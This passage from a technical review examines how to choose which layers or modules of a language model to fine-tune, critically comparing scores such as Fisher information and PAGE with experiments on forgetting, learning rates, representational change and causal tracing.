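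The proposal rests on the intuition that a layer that sharply changes the residual stream's direction contributes more to the task and should be more sensitive to changes in its weights. Across four models and two tasks, the layers that changed the direction most did tend to have the highest Fisher scores, with rank correlations of −0.76 to −0.91 between Fisher score and the similarity of the stream before and after the layer.

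These correlations may arise largely because both measures vary with depth. If early and final layers both turn the stream sharply and have large gradients, the two rankings will agree even if neither has much to do with mathematics or code. The p-values, all below 0.00001, also treat layers as independent observations, although neighbouring layers usually resemble each other. *Where to Adapt Matters* offers a theorem that sets a minimum for the Fisher score,

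$$I_\ell \ge A_\ell\,(1-\text{similarity}_\ell)$$

but the constant $A_\ell$ differs between layers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the layer with the lower similarity has the higher score.

### What layer selection gains

The resulting method, layer-selective LoRA (LS-LoRA), puts adapters only on layers with a similarity below 0.85. *Where to Adapt Matters* trained four models on mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and on commonsense questions, which the training data didn't cover. Other runs put adapters on the same number of layers, chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three tests of each kind.

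| Model | Tests | Before training | LoRA, all layers | LoRA, random layers | LS-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 32.6 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| | Commonsense | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 55.0 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| | Commonsense | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | 54.3 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| | Commonsense | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
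| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 38.1 | 55.4 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| | Commonsense | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

LS-LoRA scored highest on mathematics in every model, but it beat ordinary LoRA by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance without repeated runs. Its advantage on commonsense was much larger, 6.0 to 14.3 points, so the main benefit is less forgetting.

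Averaged over the four models, LS-LoRA scored 9.7 points higher than ordinary LoRA on commonsense tasks, and training random layers scored 4.9 points higher. About half the benefit therefore came from training fewer layers rather than from using the score to choose them. That share ranged from about a sixth in Mistral-7B to nearly all in Llama-3.2-3B.

Forgetting explains only part of the change in commonsense scores. When *Where to Adapt Matters* trained Llama-3-8B on programming instead of mathematics, ordinary LoRA raised its commonsense score from 32.0% to 61.7%. Programming examples probably didn't add that much knowledge of everyday life. More likely, the model already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions, and training changed its answers to a form the grader accepted. Some of the losses after mathematics training may also come from a change in how the models write their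 answers.

Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, uses Fisher information to choose which weights to protect. It calculates Fisher scores on earlier tasks and discourages changes to weights with high scores, on the assumption that those tasks depend on them. LS-LoRA instead trains the layers most sensitive for the new task, and if Fisher scores mostly follow depth, many of these layers will be sensitive for the old tasks too. Yet LS-LoRA kept more commonsense ability than LoRA combined with elastic weight consolidation in all four models. One possible reason is that a sensitive layer needs only a small change to learn the new task, but *Where to Adapt Matters* doesn't report how far the weights moved.

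### PAGE and a single adapter

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, trained only one adapter, on a single module. They chose the module using a score they named projected adapter gradient energy (PAGE), which estimates how much gradient an adapter would receive at the start of training.

Because B starts at zero in LoRA, changing A has no effect at first, so A receives no gradient. If G is the gradient for the whole frozen matrix, the gradient for B is

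$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top$$

PAGE is the expected squared size of this gradient, averaged over training examples and over the random starting values of A. Those values have mean zero and variance $1/(3d_{\text{in}})$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the width of the matrix's input. Averaging over them gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A^\top A\right]=\frac{r}{3d_{\text{in}}}\,I, \qquad \text{PAGE}=\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\frac{r}{3d_{\text{in}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|G_i\|^2$$

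The sum of squared gradients on the right is the matrix's total empirical Fisher information. If every adapter has the same rank and scaling, PAGE equals this total divided by the input width, times a constant. *FIM-LoRA* (2026) uses Fisher information to allocate rank and takes a similar shortcut, measuring gradients only for the B matrices.

In Llama-3.1-8B, dividing by width puts the MLP down matrix at a disadvantage. Its input is 14,336 wide, compared with 4,096 for every other kind of matrix, so it needs 3.5 times as much Fisher information to get the same score. Even so, a down matrix ranked first in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layer 1) and Qwen3-8B (layer 6). Zhang and colleagues count layers from zero, so these are the second and seventh layers.

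The choice was the same for all four datasets tested, two of general instructions, one of mathematics and one of programming, and it didn't change during training. On one of the instruction datasets, the layer 6 down matrix in Qwen3-8B received 14.7–18.2% of the total PAGE, compared with 0.4% if all 252 modules had equal shares. A sample of 32 examples is enough to find this matrix, and the process takes about two minutes on one GPU.

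Zhang and colleagues' training method, DomLoRA, puts a single rank-64 adapter on this matrix. The adapter has 1.0 million parameters in Qwen3-8B and 1.2 million in Llama, at most about 0.7% of the parameters that ordinary LoRA trains.

### Why the score picks an early MLP matrix

This concentration has little to do with any particular task. Each column of a weight matrix multiplies one number in the input vector, called a channel. At each token, the column's gradient is the channel's value times the error signal, which is the gradient at the matrix's output. A matrix gets a very high PAGE score when a large channel value and a large error signal occur at the same token.

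Zhang and colleagues found that a single channel held 92% of the input energy (the sum of squared values) at the chosen matrix in Qwen3-8B, and 93% in Llama. The same channel accounted for 91% of the matrix's gradient energy in Qwen3-8B and 97% in Llama. The error signal was strong only in early layers, and in Llama it fell by a factor of 940 from the first layer to the last.

Two other down matrices in Qwen3-8B show that neither condition is enough alone. In layer 35, the largest channel had about 17 times as much energy as the one in layer 6, but the error signal was about 600 times weaker. These two differences predict a PAGE score about 35 times lower than layer 6's, and the measured score was 38 times lower. Layer 0 had the strongest error signal, but its largest channel had 274 times less energy than layer 6's, and its score was 335 times lower.

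Other researchers had already studied these large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described how a few very large values appear abruptly in an early layer and stay almost constant until near the last layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that one or two early blocks add them to the residual stream and late blocks cancel them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traced their shape to a few columns of an early down matrix, which makes it less surprising that so much of the gradient falls on one column.

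The layers where the outliers first appear also mostly match the ones PAGE selects. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that the outliers in the closely related Llama-3-8B start inside the MLP of the second layer (layer 1 in Zhang and colleagues' numbering), just before its down matrix. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they first appear at the seventh layer in Qwen3-8B, which also agrees with PAGE. But it found that they first appear at the sixth layer in Llama-3.1-8B and the seventh in its instruction-tuned version, well after the layer PAGE selects.

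These outliers usually occur at the first token, almost regardless of the text. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B mathematics, logic and commonsense questions, as well as ordinary text to continue, ranging from about ten tokens to more than 1,000. The outliers appeared in the same layer every time, and from that layer on, the first token's vector was nearly identical across inputs. This probably explains why PAGE selects the same matrix for every dataset.

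The model clearly needs this part of the network. When Oh and colleagues zeroed five rows in each of the up and gate matrices that produce the outliers, about 0.0005% of Llama-3-8B's weights, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they kept those rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices, accuracy was still 71.0%. But this doesn't show that the model stores mathematics or programming there, because every input depends on this part.

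PAGE does not simply measure the size of the outliers. Zhang and colleagues shrank the 32 largest input channels of the chosen matrix to a quarter of their normal size, and the matrix still ranked first in both models. This is probably because later layers rescale each vector before using it. When an outlier dominates the vector, shrinking the outlier increases the gradient in roughly the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Removing the channels lowered the matrix to seventh in Qwen3-8B and 37th in Llama, but it also damaged the models, so those rankings are hard to interpret.

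### Learning more or forgetting less

DomLoRA scored higher on average than ordinary LoRA on both models. A higher average can come from learning more or from forgetting less, but only the first would suggest that the chosen matrix is an especially good place to learn. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on 100,000 general instruction examples. The trained scores are averages over three seeds, in percent.

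| Test | Before training | LoRA, all modules | DomLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 48.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.4 | 41.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 41.9 | 38.2 | 41.2 |
| Average | 61.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 |

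DomLoRA scores 3.6 points higher than ordinary LoRA on average, mostly because ordinary LoRA fell 2.8 points below the untrained model. DomLoRA rose only 0.8 points above it. Ordinary LoRA improved most on TyDiQA, where it gained 3.8 points and DomLoRA gained 1.2. Across the five tests other than TruthfulQA, DomLoRA barely changed the average, from 63.1 before training to 63.0 after, while ordinary LoRA lowered it to 61.7.

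DomLoRA raised Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 67.2% to 71.9%, a slightly larger gain than with ordinary LoRA. The model's overall average was 67.7 before training, 67.4 with ordinary LoRA and 68.6 with DomLoRA. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from one poor run of ordinary LoRA, which averaged 66.1, while the other two averaged 67.9 and 68.3.

The best evidence for DomLoRA comes from more specialised training. After training on mathematics, Llama's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 43.2% to 48.2% with DomLoRA and to 48.4% with ordinary LoRA. After training on programming, its HumanEval score rose from 56.7% to 65.9% with both methods. One adapter on one matrix therefore worked about as well as adapters everywhere for learning these skills. DomLoRA's higher overall average came from GSM8K and from MT-Bench, a conversation test, where ordinary LoRA scored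 lower than the model had before fine-tuning.

Putting adapters on all modules doesn't have to cause this much forgetting, because how a method changes the weights can matter as much as where it changes them. Zhang and colleagues also tested NoRM, a LoRA variant that removes the parts of the learned update it treats as noise. With adapters on all modules, NoRM averaged 62.4 on the general tests for Llama and 69.5 for Qwen3-8B, both higher than DomLoRA.

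Changing very few weights does not guarantee less forgetting either. Zhang and colleagues tried a single adapter on each of five modules in Llama. The PAGE scores are relative to the highest score.

| Module | PAGE | Average over seven tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Down matrix, layer 1 | 1.00 | 63.0 |
| Value matrix, layer 0 | 0.58 | 61.0 |
| Value matrix, layer 1 | 0.52 | 59.6 |
| Value matrix, layer 9 | 0.11 | 57.4 |
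| Output matrix, layer 11 | 0.11 | 55.8 |

Before training, Llama averaged 60.0 on the same tests, so three of the five adapters lowered its average. The adapter on the output matrix lowered MMLU from 64.2% to 58.4% and TyDiQA from 48.5% to 35.8%, a bigger loss than ordinary LoRA caused when applied to all 224 modules. The location of a single adapter evidently matters, at least for how much it lowers scores.

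The order fits PAGE, but five modules are too few to show that the score predicts performance. At rank 64, the adapter on the down matrix also has 3.6 times as many parameters as one on a value matrix. Zhang and colleagues didn't try any other down matrix, so the result could reflect an advantage of down matrices in general, of early layers, or of this matrix alone.

### Whether the learning rate was fair

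All these methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other rates for DomLoRA, whose average score on Llama was 62.8 at 2 × 10⁻⁵, 61.6 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 56.4 at 2 × 10⁻⁴. They did not run the same test for ordinary LoRA, its main competitor, so the comparison uses the best of three rates for DomLoRA but a rate that may not be the best for LoRA.

A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ may be too low for ordinary LoRA to learn a new task well. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics at many learning rates. With the same batch size as Zhang and colleagues used, ordinary LoRA scored 11.2% at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 20.0% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Once they tuned the rate for each method, nine newer versions of LoRA scored within one or two points of ordinary LoRA. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise found that many variants beat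 ordinary LoRA at low rates, but few had a higher best score.

The case against a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is less clear when the problem is forgetting. Ordinary LoRA did worse on Llama mainly because the model lost existing abilities. A higher rate would probably have increased that loss, and a lower one might have reduced it. With common optimizers such as AdamW, how much each weight changes depends more on the learning rate than on the size of the gradient, so at the same rate, adapters on 224 modules can change the model much more than an adapter on one.

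A fairer test would train both methods at several learning rates and compare how much each forgets when they have learned equally well. Without that test, DomLoRA's higher average doesn't show that one early matrix is a better place to learn than the whole network. The MATH-500 and HumanEval results do show, surprisingly, that training this matrix alone can be enough.

### What each score tracks

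The scores measure different properties of a model. PLoP measures yet another, choosing kinds of matrix by how strongly they amplify task inputs.

| Score | Calculated from | Task data | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | Pretrained weights | None | The spread of a matrix's singular values |
| Empirical Fisher | Gradients | Inputs and answers | How sensitive the loss is to small weight changes |
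| Input-output similarity | Activations | Inputs only | How far a layer turns the residual stream |
| PAGE | Gradients | Inputs and answers | Sensitivity, dominated by early activation outliers |

A score can use task data without being specific to the task. PAGE needs examples with answers, yet it selected the same matrix for four datasets, as a score that used no task data would have. Researchers have also done little to test whether any of the scores predicts which layers learn best. *Where to Adapt Matters* trained each layer of Llama-3.2-1B separately and found that learning and forgetting varied between layers, but it doesn't report how closely its scores matched those results.

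Three of the scores can change even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an engineer doubles every weight in one layer's up matrix and halves every weight in its down matrix. The changes cancel inside the MLP, so the model gives the same output for every input. But the down matrix's Spectrum score doubles, because its largest singular value halves while its signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The down matrix's gradients also double, so its Fisher information and PAGE score quadruple. The input-output similarity doesn't change.

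Rescaling the matrices in this way would also change how the model responds to training at a given learning rate, so these scores may still help engineers decide where to put adapters. But the rescaling doesn't move the computation, so a high score can't by itself show where a capability lies.

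## Are the layers that change most the ones that need to change?

Instead of scoring layers in advance, a researcher can fine-tune the whole model and see which layers change most. These are usually the layers nearest the output, yet they are often among the worst to train alone.

### Large changes in the last layers, better results further in

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It measures representational change partly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether texts that had similar activations before fine-tuning still do afterwards. A layer scores 1 if fine-tuning hasn't altered these similarities. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94. The average activation vector moved by less than one unit in most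 layers but by more than 12 near the end.

The study also fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how far each layer's weights moved:

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)}=\sqrt{\sum_{M}\left\|M_{\text{after}}-M_{\text{before}}\right\|_F^2}$$

Here M stands for each of the four attention matrices in turn, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In OLMo 2 13B, the result was about 0.05 in the early layers and climbed after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last layer. This measure leaves out the MLP, which usually holds most of a layer's weights, so including it might rank the layers differently. It also measures absolute change, so a layer with large weights can score high even if it changed little in proportion.

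The study then divided each model into fifths and put LoRA adapters on some of the fifths, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent and numbers the fifths from the input, because the first fifth is called "bottom" in one place in the study and "top" in another. The base scores come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models.

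| Model | Base model, shown a few examples | LoRA on all layers | Best inner placement | Placement at one end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | – | 19 | – | 13.5 (last fifth) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.5 | 28 | 37.5 (second fifth) | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75.1 | 27 | 30 (second to fourth fifths) | 22 (first fifth) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 78.8 | 29 | 32 (second and third fifths) | 25 (first fifth) |

Adapters on inner layers did better than adapters on every layer, while adapters on the last fifth of the layers, where the weights move most, did poorly. The inner-layer advantage is large only in the 7B model, and the best placement differs from model to model. The study reports the same tendency in Mistral-7B but gives placement scores only for OLMo 2.

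A finer test divided OLMo 2 13B's layers into tenths and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising hateful text. Accuracy rose from 45.0% with adapters on the first tenth to 47.7% on the fifth, then fell to 38.2% on the last. This fits the GSM8K pattern, but ToxiGen normally has two labels, so even the best score may be no better than guessing.

All the GSM8K scores after fine-tuning are far below the base models' scores when the prompt includes a few worked examples. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the training data for these models included GSM8K's training problems. The models could therefore solve many such problems before anyone added an adapter, so 37.5% can't measure how much mathematics the second fifth learned.

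Either fine-tuning damaged the models or the test conditions were much harder, perhaps because the prompts had no examples. Harder test conditions seem more likely, since other measurements show little damage. The perplexity of OLMo 2 13B on one set of prompts was 14.53 before training, 14.70 after LoRA on all layers, 14.65 after LoRA on the last fifth and 14.54 after LoRA on the third and fourth fifths. The differences favour the inner layers but are only about 1%. The advantage on GSM8K may therefore come partly from producing answers in the expected form.

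Still, the poor GSM8K results from training only the last layers of Llama-3-8B with *DiaBlo* point the same way.

### Why nearness to the loss can enlarge a change

*A Layer-wise Analysis* suggests that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the network, so the last layers change most. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the signal was far stronger in the first layers than in the last. Its strength at each layer depends on how strongly a change there affects the output.

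Suppose an early layer adds a number v to the residual stream and a late layer adds a number u. The layers in between pass on only half of any change in v, so the output changes by

$$\Delta u+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta v$$

Training has to raise the output by 1. Gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its effect on the output and ends with Δu = 0.8 and Δv = 0.4. The late layer has changed twice as much, but it didn't need to change, because raising v alone by 2 would also have raised the output by 1.

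If the layers in between doubled a change in v instead of halving it, the early layer would change more, with Δu = 0.2 and Δv = 0.4 after training. The optimizer also matters, because AdamW largely cancels differences in gradient size. In the first case, it would raise both numbers by about 0.67. Either layer alone could learn the task in all these cases, so we can't tell from the size of the changes which layer needs to change.

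The last layers write almost directly to the output head, so they can also make superficial changes quickly, such as making the typical wording of the training answers more likely. This lowers the loss at every token, even where the model was already right. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that token's score is still 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training keeps raising the score. These updates change the weights and lower the loss without helping the model solve more problems.

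Representational change has a further bias towards later layers, because each layer's activations include the changes from earlier layers. Suppose each of 32 layers changes what it adds to the residual stream by the same amount, in unrelated directions. The total change grows with the square root of depth, so it is twice as large after layer 32 as after layer 8, even though every layer contributed equally. A measure that divides by the size of the stream may rise less steeply, because the stream usually grows with depth too.

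### Billa's equal-step control

If the last layers change most only because they receive larger updates, the pattern should disappear when every layer receives updates of the same relative size. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this as part of a set of 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but they also included Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network.

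In each run, Billa recorded the activations for 290 short texts at seven depths, before and after training. The main measure of change was Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after centring and rescaling the two sets of activations and rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 to √2. Billa fitted a straight line to the seven distances against depth, so a positive slope means change tends to increase towards the output.

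The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs without the equal-step control and almost flat, at −0.03, in the other. The 190 runs included some with LoRA, some with the first half of the layers frozen, and some with the same learning rate everywhere. The architecture mostly determined how sharply the change concentrated at the end. By a CKA-based measure, the last of the seven depths accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and 41% in BERT-base.

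But the slope can be positive even when the distance falls in later layers. When Billa trained Pythia-160m, a small language model, to produce sentence vectors, the distance was 0.13 near the input, 1.18 at 40% of the depth and only 0.57 at the output. The fitted line still sloped upwards, at 0.42. Frozen layers also showed change. In BERT-base with the first half of the layers frozen, the distance at 40% depth was 0.090, not much less than the 0.113 in a standard run, presumably because the embeddings, which come before those layers, were still training.

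For the equal-step control, Billa let AdamW take an ordinary step and then rescaled the update of each layer so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|}=0.001$$

For example, if a layer's weights have a norm of 100 and AdamW changes them by 0.02, the control multiplies the update by five to make it 0.1. If AdamW changes another layer of the same size by 0.5, the control divides that update by five. The direction of each layer's update stays the same.

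### Where the pattern survived

Billa applied the control to five models and four training objectives. Two of the objectives are ordinary word prediction and filling in hidden stretches of text. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive, train a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. Each cell shows the slope in standard training, then the slope under the control.

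| Model | Word prediction | Hidden stretches | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

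The slope stayed clearly positive in 12 of the 20 cases, was close to zero in three and became clearly negative in five. In BERT it stayed positive for every objective. In OPT and GPT-2 it did so for every objective except SimCSE, which made it negative in OPT and close to zero in GPT-2. In CodeGen it stayed positive only for the first two objectives, and in Pythia for none.

Billa relates this to how the layers are built. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, attention updates the residual stream first, and the MLP then takes the result as input. In Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP take the same stream as input, and the layer adds their outputs. But this difference doesn't explain the results in larger models. With word prediction under the control, the slope was 0.10 in OPT-1.3B and 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B, so the model with parallel parts now had the steeper slope.

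Billa concludes that the rise towards the output has several causes, whose influence varies with architecture, objective and scale. The control shows that larger updates to late layers can't be the whole explanation, at least in the 12 cases where a clear slope remained. But it doesn't show that those layers need to change more, because changes accumulate along the residual stream even when every layer receives updates of equal relative size, and this alone could produce a positive slope.

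The control also equalises only the size of each step. If one layer's updates keep pointing the same way while another's keep reversing, the first layer will end up much further from where it started.

The cases where the slope vanished are also hard to interpret. Under the control, word prediction in Pythia-160m changed the activations by 0.37 near the input, 0.96 at 40% depth and 0.48 at the output. The slope is zero because the change peaks in the middle rather than being even across layers. In standard training the change at 40% depth was 0.09, so the control made the change there about ten times larger and didn't just redistribute the change that standard training produces.

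In the contrastive runs on Pythia and CodeGen, most distances under the control were between 0.9 and 1.2 at every depth. Distances this close to the maximum of 1.41 leave little room for differences between layers. Billa suggests that the early layers receive almost no gradient in such runs, and that scaling up their tiny updates mostly amplifies noise. The slope's disappearance in these runs is therefore weak evidence about what caused it.

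### Training the layers that change most

Billa also tested directly whether the layers with the most representational change are good places to train. In separate runs, Billa put LoRA adapters on the layers whose activations had changed most, on the same number of random layers, and on all layers, adjusting the rank so that each setup had about the same number of trainable parameters. The table gives the final loss after 2,000 steps, averaged over two seeds (lower is better).

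| Model | Objective | High-change layers | Random layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Word prediction | 2.440 | 2.305 | 2.257 |
| | Next sentence | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| | SimCSE | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Mamba-130m | Word prediction | 1.178 | 1.180 | 1.148 |
| | SimCSE | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| | Barlow Twins | 96.55 | 97.73 | 94.39 |

In Mamba, the high-change layers beat random ones on all three objectives, but by only 0.002 on word prediction. In BERT, the high-change layers did worse than random ones by 0.135 on word prediction, and the differences on the other two objectives were tiny. The next-sentence task has two possible answers, so guessing gives a loss of about 0.693, and by that standard none of the three placements had learned much.

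Billa suggests that targeting high-change layers helps more in Mamba because its changes are more concentrated. Even in Mamba, though, spreading adapters over all layers gave the lowest loss, as it did in every other comparison except SimCSE in BERT, where it tied. This differs from the GSM8K results for OLMo 2 in *A Layer-wise Analysis*, where tuning only the inner layers gave more correct answers than tuning all layers. But Billa measured loss on the training objective, and adapters on more layers may lower that loss without giving better answers.

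In another experiment, Billa trained only the last layers and gradually added earlier ones until the loss was within 5% of that from full fine-tuning. For word prediction, Mamba needed only the last two of its 24 layers, while BERT needed the last six of its 12. Both models needed every layer for SimCSE. Training only the last layers is therefore sometimes enough, but Billa didn't try training the same number of early or middle layers, which might have been enough too.

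### Change compared with causal importance

A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning without mattering much to the finished model. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. They then compared how much layers changed with how important they were.

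The study tracked change in three ways. The first used KL divergence to measure how far each head's attention pattern shifted. The second applied the model's output head to each layer's activations to see how well it could already produce the correct answer from them. The third used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarity of two sets of activations.

To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. It estimates the importance of every connection, or edge, between two components of the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues ran each input twice, once intact and once with the crucial words masked. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

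$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}\cdot\Delta a_v\right]\right|$$

where $\Delta a_v$ is the difference that masking makes to what v receives from u, and the gradient is the sensitivity of the answer's score to that input. If the masking lowers an input by 0.3 and the answer's score has a gradient of 2 there, the estimated effect is 0.6. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores in each layer.

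Because this is only an approximation, they checked it by actually patching the high-scoring edges. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The high-scoring edges matter more, although patching random ones also lowers performance substantially.

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. Importance was also concentrated in fewer layers than attention change. Li and colleagues measured this concentration with an entropy that is 1 when every layer has an equal share and 0 when one layer has everything. Importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and attention change scored substantially higher. Measured by CKA, representations changed most in about the last tenth of the network, as in the OLMo 2 models.

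Li and colleagues describe change and importance as "only weakly correlated". They base this on plots and entropies and don't give a correlation across layers, so it is unclear how weak the relation is. Entropy can't show whether the two are correlated, since two measures can be concentrated to different degrees and still peak in the same layer. The main measure of change also covers only attention, while many of the important edges involve MLPs.

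We would expect weak agreement if fine-tuning mostly uses existing abilities. A component that already did its part of the task before fine-tuning can be vital to the fine-tuned model without having changed. Applying the output head at each depth adds another bias, because an early layer may hold the information needed for an answer in a form that the output head can't decode. In OLMo 2 32B, this method predicted the next token with less than 5% accuracy throughout the first 50 layers, even though those layers surely do something useful.

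### Undoing the changes

The most direct way to test whether a layer needed to change is to restore its old weights. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) did this with image classifiers they had trained from random weights. They reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, left the others as trained, and tested the network without further training.

In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined accuracy, while resetting any later layer did little harm. How far a layer's weights had moved didn't obviously predict which resets would hurt accuracy. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, extended the test to language models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. They found that several scores calculated from the weights alone could not be used to tell which layers a model needs.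 The skewed weight norms that inspired LISA were a similarly poor guide to which parts need training.

If resetting a layer does no harm, that shows only that the model can do without that layer's changes while it keeps all the others. When Zhang and colleagues took a deep network and reset at once all the layers that could each be reset without harm, it performed badly. Leaving layers untrained from the start is a different test. ResNet-50, an image classifier, had an error rate of 34.7% on a large set of photographs after normal training. The rate averaged 38.5% after a single block was reset, and was 44.4% when many blocks had stayed at their starting weights throughout training.

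*A Layer-wise Analysis* ran a comparable test on fine-tuned language models by swapping blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first fifth of the base model's layers with their fine-tuned versions lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The study interprets this as evidence that useful new knowledge lies in the middle layers, but these effects are only one to three answers in a thousand. They are better evidence that fine-tuning barely affected MMLU accuracy, regardless of where the weights changed.

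*DiaBlo* includes a more informative test, which removes most of the weight change from every layer at once. After full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the researchers kept 1/64 of that change, rescaled it and added it back to the pretrained model. Keeping square blocks along the diagonal of each matrix gave 65.5% accuracy, and keeping random individual weights gave 64.1%. Training only the diagonal blocks from the start gave 67.7%, so discarding more than 98% of the change lowered accuracy only slightly. Some of that accuracy may not depend on the change, since the closely related Llama-3.1-8B scores 56.5% without fine-tuning when its prompt includes examples.

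But the result depended on which 1/64 of the change was kept. Keeping random whole rows, each holding the weights for one input channel, gave only 24.1%. The fine-tuned model apparently needed changes to the weights for many input channels, though it could do without nearly all of the individual weight changes.

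## Are the parts that compute a capability the best places to train it?

If the size of a weight change doesn't show where a model needed to change, researchers could instead find the parts of the pretrained model that carry out a capability, train those and freeze the rest. The evidence for this approach is mixed. An early test found almost no connection between where a model recalls a fact and where an edit to that fact works, even though improving a step would seem to require changing the part that performs it.

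### How causal tracing locates a fact

Causal tracing is a version of activation patching designed for facts. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves the activations. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, restores the saved activation at one token and layer, and measures how far the probability recovers:

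$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring one activation raises the probability to 0.5, the effect is 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. A large effect means the activation carries much of the information behind the answer. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five layers at a time and used the highest effect at any token as the layer's score.

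The ROME editing method edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because such traces, averaged over many facts, showed the largest effects in fairly early MLPs. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, many appeared to be stored well outside the layers that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, normally edit. The effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. If location matters for editing, an edit at layer 6 should work better on the facts that trace to layer 6.

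### Editing the facts that tracing located

A fact's tracing effect did not predict how well editing it would work. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The layer that ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME works almost equally well at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% presumably reflects little more than its failure at that layer. This similarity across layers also leaves hardly any variation for tracing to explain.

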